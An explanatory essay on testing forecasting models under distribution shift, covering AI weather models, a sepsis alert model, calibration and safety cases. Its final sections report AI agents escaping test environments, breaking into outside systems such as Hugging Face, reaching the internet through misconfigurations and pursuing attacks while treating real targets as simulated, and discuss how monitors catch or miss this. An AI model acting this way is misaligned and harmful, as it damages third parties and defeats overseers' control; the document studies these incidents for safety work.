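| All times with a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3–5) anywhere removed | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from the Western Pacific only | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

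The test storms were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens, and these storms reached pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The copies trained without strong cyclones had no tropical pressures below 988 hPa in their data, and their forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than that limit, these copies predicted that it would weaken. The control in the second row of the table shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

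All versions forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms about equally well, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem. A forecaster using the version trained without strong cyclones would have known where Hurricane Lee was going in 2023 but expected a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

The last two rows are more encouraging. FourCastNet could apply what it learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to those in another. It could not learn the same thing from storms outside the tropics, even though these often have equally low pressure. This is probably because different physical processes drive them.

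A real storm gave similar results. In April 2024, the area around Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the highest amount there in the training data (33 mm). Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, stayed below 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute the successes to similar storms elsewhere in the training data that were just as wet or wetter. They call this translocation, and found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. The case is less certain than the cyclone experiment because they lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast or AIFS without those similar storms. But it matches the results for flood models, which predicted floods that were new to one river but had precedents on other rivers in the training data.

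### Records and the choice of rival

Withholding storms from training data shows what a model can learn, but forecasters want to know which available model to use when a weather record is about to be broken. Two teams gave opposite answers in 2026.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every occasion in 2018 and 2020 when heat, cold or wind at a place broke its record from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, many of them from neighbouring places in the same heatwave. The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model, across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft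 ceiling. The ranking stayed the same when the team chose cases by forecast instead of outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma does not explain HRES's advantage on the records.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of forecast. The AI models in that study were trained to minimise the squared error of a single number, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome. If the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 42°C and an 80% chance of reaching 37°C, the average is 38°C, so even a perfect forecast of the average would not predict a record. A single simulation would predict one a fifth of the time, so it will look better on the days when the record falls.

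Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts for 2022. For record heat three days ahead, two AI models had Brier skill scores of 24% and 21% relative to ECMWF's physical ensemble. The statistically corrected physical ensemble scored 14%. Between 39% and 45% of heat records exceeded every member of the uncorrected physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models.

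The second AI model's skill on heat records was only 1% to 2% in Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, below its worldwide figure. The ranking of the models also depended on which dataset was used as the truth. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When forecasts were judged against ERA5, the AI models no longer had a clear lead, and the physical ensemble predicted records better at some times of day. When they were judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% to 19%.

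The second study is the fairer guide for a forecaster choosing between ensembles, although it covers only one year and one variable. It does not show that AI models can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a limit. A local record, such as Dubai's, is often within the range of the model's training data from other places. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues argue in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (2026) that AI weather models have not yet been properly assessed in depth.

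### Good seasons and weak extrapolation

AI weather forecasting has had its best results so far in hurricane seasons. DeepMind's hurricane model has run live since June 2025. Alet and colleagues settled its design using data from 2022, then tested it on 2023 to 2025, retraining it for each test year on data up to the end of the previous year. In 2023 and 2024, its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also forecast storm strength better than a specialised US hurricane model.

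The 2026 season has confirmed much of this. Up to 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's own, and its intensity forecasts were about as good, as Lowry reported for Local 10. In October, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted a landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). One storm is weak evidence, and the centre's Wallace Hogsett told Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that performance over a whole season matters more. In 2026, the centre added the model to some of the blended forecasts its staff consult. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, still warns in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts,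 but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

These results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure, partly because extremes hardly affect an average. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If an AI model's error is twice a physical model's inside cyclones but 10% lower everywhere else, its average error is still about 9% lower. Even a score restricted to cyclones can hide a rare failure. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

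Second, a storm's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are ordinary even when the storm is unusual. Its strength depends more on what happens near its centre. Chalumeau and colleagues found that an earlier DeepMind model predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak. They left out 12 other storms because at least one model produced too few usable tracks. ECMWF's own AI model had a similar problem that year. Lowry describes its tracks as about as good as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of strength were worse than simple climatology.

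DeepMind largely solved the problem of its forecast winds being too weak by adding data on extremes. Global weather data are too coarse to contain a cyclone's strongest winds, so Alet and colleagues also trained the hurricane model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model's success with strong storms is therefore not evidence that it could forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, argues that a lack of detailed data on the inside of storms still limits forecasts of their intensity.

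Most storms in any season resemble earlier ones, and yearly retraining adds last year's extremes to the model's training data. Accurate forecasts in one season support a claim about the next season if it brings similar storms. Little else supports a claim about a storm unlike any on record, because nobody can yet explain in detail why the model's forecasts succeed or fail.

### New hospitals

The first real distribution shift for a medical prediction model usually occurs when a hospital that did not help develop it starts using it. The patients may be older or sicker, and the staff may order different tests. Medical researchers therefore distinguish between internal validation, which uses data from patients at the original hospitals, and external validation, which uses data from patients elsewhere.

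Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels of calibration to check:

| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the event |
| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too cautious overall |
| Moderate | Of the patients given any particular risk, such as 20%, that share have the event |
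| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics |

The usual expected calibration error tests for something close to the moderate level. Van Calster and colleagues consider the strong level unrealistic and recommend aiming for the moderate level. At that level, a doctor who treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a sensible threshold will do at least as well on average as one who treats everybody or nobody.

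To check the weak level, researchers fit a line to the log-odds of the outcome at the new hospital:

logit(P(event)) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the model's prediction. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions need no correction. A value of b below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Suppose a hospital has two equal groups of patients with true risks of 20% and 30%, and the model predicts 5% and 45%. The average prediction is 25%, which matches the average true risk, so the model passes at the first level. But the fitted values are a = −0.81 and b = 0.20, so it fails at the second.

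The hospital can correct the predictions with the same equation, a method called local recalibration. It puts each prediction through the fitted line, which turns 5% into 20% and 45% into 30%. Fixing a at 0 gives temperature scaling with T = 1/b, and fixing b at 1 gives the correction for label shift. Like both of those corrections, recalibration with a positive b can't improve a model's ranking of patients.

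Recalibration also needs enough outcomes. A common rule in medical statistics is to have at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, and about 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. A large hospital can record this many outcomes for a common illness within months.

Reporting rules make it harder to leave out unfavourable results. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. It covers where the patients came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and handled missing data, and how well calibrated the model was. A separate checklist for language models, TRIPOD-LLM, followed in 2025. Because these rules are about reporting, a study of a bad model can satisfy all of them.

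### The Epic sepsis model

An older case shows why hospitals need external validation. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that gave each patient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic itself reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The area under the curve was 0.63, and the scores were poorly calibrated. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the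 patients with sepsis it flagged had not already received timely antibiotics.

Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms but could not have raised the area under the curve. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

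The change to the inputs addressed a deeper problem, which is that a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input can "predict" sepsis without telling the doctor anything new. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the original model on 77,582 hospital stays, also in Michigan. In Murphy's terms, the model's predictions had some quality, with an area under the curve of 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They had almost no value, because the figure fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, when the analysis included only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

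In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster and colleagues argue that hospitals differ too much, and change too much over time, for a prediction model ever to count as validated. They recommend checking models repeatedly in many places, much as weather services already do every day.

### Do the conditions hold for language models?

These routines work because of four conditions, which weather forecasting meets much better than medicine does. Language models meet them only in part.

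| Condition | Hurricane forecasts | Sepsis alerts | Safety of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many observed outcomes | Yes for ordinary storms, few for the strongest | Yes, thousands in a year at a large hospital | Yes for common errors, few for serious harm |
| A stable target | Position and wind speed | Depends on the definition of sepsis | Depends on the rules for acceptable replies and on the grader |
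| A fixed model | Retrained yearly, with every forecast archived | Fixed between software updates | New versions and new standing instructions every few weeks or months |
| A subject that does not react | Storms do not react | Doctors treat patients after an alert | Models may recognise tests, and users adapt |

The shortage of outcomes is the hardest problem to overcome. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records, and 4% of the summaries contain a serious error. Staff would find about 100 errors by checking 2,500 summaries, enough to recalibrate the model's confidence for that hospital. To find 100 cases of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 summaries, they would have to check about ten million. Many outcomes also remain unknown, because a company rarely learns what a user did with bad advice.

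A model can seem to improve or decline when only the definition of what it predicts has changed. Weather services reduce this problem by agreeing on common definitions, though even they can disagree about whether a temperature broke a record. ECMWF calculates scores for weather services independently, but no outside organisation could do this for OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, because they relied on the company's private conversations and its own grader.

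Weather models do change, so the third condition is a matter of degree. DeepMind's yearly tests test a fixed recipe, which produces a slightly different model each year. They support a claim about next year's model because the recipe stays the same. A new language model often has a new recipe, so its predecessor's record is weaker evidence.

Weather services can also test a new model on old cases, and the comparison is fair because forecasts don't affect the weather. Replaying old conversations with a new model is less fair, because the users' messages depended on the old model's replies.

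Whether the last condition holds depends partly on which outcome is scored. Hurricane warnings affect how many people are hurt but not the storm's track, so forecasters can score their track predictions without accounting for the public's response. Similarly, testers can score a language model's reply instead of its consequences. That does not help if the model behaves differently because it detects a test, or if people who want harmful help keep rewording their requests until they get it.

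For frequent errors, a company that uses a language model can adopt much of the routine used in weather forecasting and medicine. It can record a forecast of the error rate before release, compare it with a "no change" forecast, and report results separately for each group of users. It can also repeat the check after every update and in each new workplace, as one would when moving a medical model to a new hospital.

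### Can a model of an open system be verified at all?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that all such testing does less than its name implies. They use "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a branch of mathematics, where everything relevant is specified. A river valley is an open system because nobody knows all the inputs, and even the measurements depend on assumptions.

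A match between a model's predictions and the data doesn't prove that the model is true, because two errors may cancel out, or several different models may fit equally well, like the two imaginary flood models that differ only above 60 mm/day. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model only partially, and that models are most useful for guiding further study. Their argument was about the earth sciences, but it also applies to a language model in public use, which is at least as open a system as a river valley.

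Forecasters can accept this argument and carry on, because they rarely claim that a model is true. They make narrower claims, such as that next season's average five-day track error in the Atlantic will be below 300 km. A false model can meet that limit, and anyone can check whether it did when the season ends in November. The claim covers only that season, so forecasters have to make a new one for the next year's model and climate.

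Applying one season's results to the next still assumes that the two seasons are similar. Short, bounded claims make this assumption smaller and allow it to be tested every year, but they do not remove it. This approach also depends on being able to survive a failed test. A hurricane centre that forecasts poorly one season can correct its model before the next. But if the claim is that a language model will never help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, the first observed failure comes too late to be a useful test.

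## How does test evidence become a safety case?

Five thousand tests without a failure support a safety claim only if somebody explains why those tests represent the use the claim covers. A safety case puts that explanation in writing so that others can check it for mistakes.

### The parts of a safety case

The claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model warns of at least nine in ten floods". The conditions of use specify where and when it applies. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for example that the model warned of all 29 floods in a test and that future floods will resemble those 29. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate. If all 29 floods came from three storms, the results are still correct, but they give the claim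 much less support.

People often leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case that gives evidence for its claim of "no risk of novel cyberattack" but no reasoning to connect the two. If testers try and fail to get a model to carry out an attack, the reader still needs to know why they would have succeeded had the model been capable of it.

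Engineers usually break the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test or calculation to support. Many draw the result as a tree, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation. About three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation by 2014.

### Two proposals for AI

Two accounts from 2026 disagree about how much of this practice AI developers can adopt. Feakins and colleagues want developers to follow established safety engineering much more closely. They mainly object that developers usually start a safety case for advanced AI when the model is finished, and then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers instead argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that made a crash unlikely, with tests as one part of that record.

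In the established method, engineers list the hazards before they build anything. They remove the hazards they can, make the rest less likely or less harmful, and write down the risk that remains. A named risk owner must then accept that risk or pay to reduce it further. British regulators expect the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means the owner may stop only when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The strongest reason for this approach is that developers can change a dangerous design while changes are still cheap. It also makes a particular person responsible for the remaining risk.

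*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues that the established method of building safety cases is not enough on its own. That method works best when engineers design a system to a precise specification and the same input always produces the same output. But developers of large AI models discover many of a model's abilities after training it, so they cannot list all the hazards beforehand. The paper proposes reusable patterns of argument for four situations: hazards that emerge during testing, comparisons with an existing system when nobody knows the right answers, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Whenever a test reveals a new ability, the developers add the hazard it creates and revise the case.

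The two accounts are compatible, since Feakins and colleagues also want cases to change throughout a system's life and accept that some traditional methods, such as mathematical proof, will be hard to apply to large neural networks. They differ mainly on how many hazards developers can foresee. Hydrologists can foresee most of the ways a flood model could fail, so the established method suits it well. A general-purpose language model needs that method too, but its developers will also keep discovering hazards they did not foresee.

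### A case for flood warnings

The invented flood claim from the start was that the model would warn of 99 in 100 floods, with 95% confidence, in storms of up to 150 mm of rain a day. By the rule of three, supporting this claim takes about 300 independent floods without a miss. If water reaches houses somewhere in the valley every two years, that requires about 600 years of records.

Suppose the developers collect 33 independent test floods from this valley and similar ones, all from years after the training data end, and the model warned of every one. Only four of the floods followed more than 100 mm of rain in a day. Four successes are compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%, so the evidence for the largest storms is very weak. The other 29 floods are just enough to support a miss rate of at most 10%. The developers therefore have to weaken the claim:

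> Version 3 of the model gives twelve hours' warning of at least nine in ten floods that reach houses, with at most three false alarms per flood. The claim covers eight listed sites, storms of up to 100 mm of rain a day, and the valley's present dams, land use, gauges and weather feed. The evidence supports the nine-in-ten minimum with 95% confidence.

The limit on false alarms is necessary because a system that gives a warning every day never misses a flood. The argument then needs at least these steps:

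| Step | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model can predict a flow high enough to trigger a warning at each site | The output ceiling, and the highest flow it predicted in artificial storms | Houses at one site flood only at a higher flow |
| It warns of floods within the range | 29 independent test floods without a miss | The developers used the same floods to choose the model |
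| Floods in other valleys are a fair substitute for floods here | Tests on rivers left out of the training data | This valley has more snow than the others |
| The warning threshold allows for forecast errors | Past errors, grouped by predicted flow | Errors grow faster than the ensemble spread |
| Staff can tell when a storm will exceed the range | Old rain forecasts compared with the rain that fell | The forecast is too low, or a gauge fails |
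| The valley has not changed | A yearly survey of dams and land use | A new dam opens between surveys |

The first step determines which sites the claim can cover. To trigger a warning, the predicted flow has to pass the level at which water reaches houses, but it doesn't have to match the flood's peak. A model that never predicts more than 60 mm/day can therefore trigger warnings for a village that floods at 35 mm/day, but not for one that floods at 70 mm/day.

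### Ranking errors and measuring them

Some uses of the model's uncertainty need only a correct ranking. If the duty hydrologist has time to check three of the eight sites by hand, she can choose the three with the largest ensemble spread, even if every spread is a quarter of the size it should be.

The warning threshold depends on the size of the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts a flow of 25 mm/day with a spread of 3, at a site where houses flood at 35. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the chance of a flood is about 0.04%, and nobody would issue a warning. However, when Gallant and Wilson's ensemble predicted high flows, its errors were about four times the spread. If the same ratio held here, the standard deviation would be 12 and the chance of a flood would be about 20%. The developers therefore have to set the threshold using errors measured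 at similar predicted flows.

### Leaving the range and withdrawing the claim

Above 100 mm of rain a day, the safety case no longer relies on the model. The system issues a warning automatically and the duty hydrologist takes over. Such storms are rare, so this adds few false alarms.

Staff have to make this switch before the rain falls, so they have to rely on a forecast. If past storms of more than 100 mm were often forecast at only 70 mm, staff should switch at a forecast of 70 mm. Missing data should also count as outside the range, since gauges are most likely to fail in the worst storms. The developers should also record how well the hydrologist's warnings work, because residents are at risk even in floods the claim doesn't cover.

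The developers should withdraw the claim after a single missed flood. With one miss in 30 floods, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 15%, which is above the 10% limit. The model would need 16 more floods without a miss to bring the bound back below the limit. They should also withdraw the claim if a dam opens, a gauge moves or the weather feed changes. A new version of the model needs a new safety case, although the developers can quickly run it on the old floods.

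Even if the claim is true, the system may miss one flood in ten. In Feakins and colleagues' terms, somebody has to own that risk, perhaps the valley's council. If a cheap siren linked to an upstream gauge would warn of some of the missed floods, the council could hardly argue that the risk was already as low as reasonably practicable.

### The same case for a language-model assistant

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to answer patients' questions. A claim of the same form might be:

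> When version 7 of the assistant runs with its current instructions and no access to tools, at most one in 100,000 of its replies contains advice that could seriously harm a patient. The claim covers written questions in English from adult patients of this clinic. The evidence supports it with 95% confidence.

Several steps that the flood developers could support have little or no evidence here:

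| Step | Flood warnings | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The design permits safe behaviour | The output ceiling can rule out unsuitable sites | No comparable calculation |
| The failure rate is below the limit | 29 floods without a miss | Needs about 300,000 independent replies without a failure |
| Reviewers recognise every failure | Water in houses is easy to see | Nobody knows how many harmful replies the reviewers miss |
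| Test cases represent real use | Tests on later years and other rivers | Partial evidence from replaying old conversations, but the model may recognise a test |
| The size of the uncertainty is right | Measured errors at similar flows | Calibration on one subject often fails on another |
| Staff can tell when conditions are outside the range | Rainfall in millimetres | No agreed measure of how unfamiliar a question is |
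| Conditions stay the same | A survey of the valley | The supplier may change the model, and patients may ask new kinds of question |

The number of tests is a practical problem because a clinic with 500 replies a day would need 600 days to collect 300,000, and doctors would have to check them. The clinic could deal with changes to the model by requiring its supplier to keep version 7 available. But it has no easy way to find out how many harmful replies its reviewers miss, or whether the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test.

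How the clinic uses the model's confidence determines whether the safety case needs accurate confidence values or only a good ranking. A nurse who has time to check 50 replies a day can pick the 50 with the lowest confidence, which requires only a good ranking. If the clinic sends every reply with more than 99% confidence unchecked, those confidence values have to be accurate for the questions its patients ask.

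The clinic can avoid some of the missing steps by removing hazards, as the established method recommends. For example, it could limit the assistant to booking appointments, or have a nurse approve any reply about medicines. The safety case for those replies would then depend mostly on the nurse, and the clinic would need evidence that she catches errors even when most of the replies she reads are fine.

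Limited use can also reveal hazards that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways earlier tests had not shown when a few employees used it. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends a similar process. This process depends on the early failures being mild enough to learn from.

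### Testing the detector

A developer might try to supply the missing step with a detector, a program that recognises unfamiliar questions and passes them to a person. Suppose 1% of the clinic's questions fall outside the claim's conditions and the assistant might fail on all of them. If the detector catches a share d of these questions, the rest can add as much as

1% × (1 − d)

to the overall failure rate. A detector that catches 99% still leaves up to 10 failures per 100,000 replies, ten times the limit. Even one that catches 99.9% could use up the whole limit. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches 99.9%, the developer would need about 3,000 unfamiliar questions without a miss.

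The test questions also have to be unfamiliar to the detector. If the developers tune it on questions about children and test it on more questions about children, they learn little about how it handles a question about a drug released last month. If it catches only half of the questions about new drugs, and all the unfamiliar questions are of that kind, the possible failure rate is 500 times the limit. A better test leaves whole kinds of question out of the tuning data, just as hydrologists leave out whole rivers. But 3,000 unfamiliar questions of six kinds cover only those six kinds, so the result may not apply to a seventh.

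A detector that monitors only inputs also cannot reveal concept shift, so a person needs to watch for events that change the right answers, such as new medical guidance for the clinic or new dams in the valley.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This evidence is useful but limited, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it strengthened its monitoring.

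An incident in September is better evidence, because OpenAI had not staged it. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. One detection is still weak evidence of how many such events the monitors would miss.

### How developers use safety cases now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any reinforcement-learning run for their most advanced models before continuing it. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

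OpenAI's training safety guidelines include a search for defeaters, or holes in the safety case. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a colleague from outside the team that wrote the case looks for these holes and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

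OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers more of a model's life. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and it trains its strongest models without live internet access. Once people use the model for real work, isolation is no longer practical, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

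OpenAI has also connected safety cases to the software that runs its models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved case. The software checks a central service called Control Room before the model can produce more output. After an order to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, no job can continue. OpenAI can therefore quickly stop jobs that depend on a withdrawn safety claim. The September incident led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

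These rules address part of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, because the argument now starts before training ends and continues after release. But the rules only cover procedure, so a company can follow them and still have a weak case. Most of the reviewers also work for the company whose model they are reviewing. To limit this problem, the September guidelines give an oversight committee and auditors access to the cases. How well this works will depend on how much the auditors can check and whether they can stop a run.

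### When a stated condition is false

A safety case can fail because one of its conditions was never true. For example, developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them practice targets, often with the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The argument that such a test is safe depends on the model having no internet access, so that it cannot harm anyone outside the test.

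In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during testing. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

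More tests of the same kind would not have made the argument sound. A model in a sealed environment cannot reach outside systems however badly it behaves, so thousands of harmless runs in that environment are no evidence about what it would do with a connection. One wrong setting can affect every run, so the runs are not independent evidence about whether the environment is sealed either, and Anthropic needed to check the connection itself.

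The models' own behaviour should have been a second layer of protection, but it failed too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that their surroundings were simulated. After studying the incidents more closely, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting signs that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

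Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. None included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built one, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true in this test, so the result is weak evidence about what they would do on the real internet.

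The incidents also show why a detector needs its own test. When Anthropic ran several monitors on the records, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Data from the network itself would be harder for the model's reasoning to distort.

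Both 2026 accounts of safety cases help explain what went wrong. An open network connection is an ordinary hazard, so a traditional hazard list for the test should have included it, along with a check before each run. How the models interpreted evidence about their surroundings is harder to foresee, and Anthropic only learned from the incidents how serious it could be.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor the tests as they run. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the new instruction still applies, whereas the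 old wording becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real.

Checking the environment before a test cannot guarantee that it will stay isolated. In OpenAI's July incident, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed environment. Anthropic has therefore added a program to its tests that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
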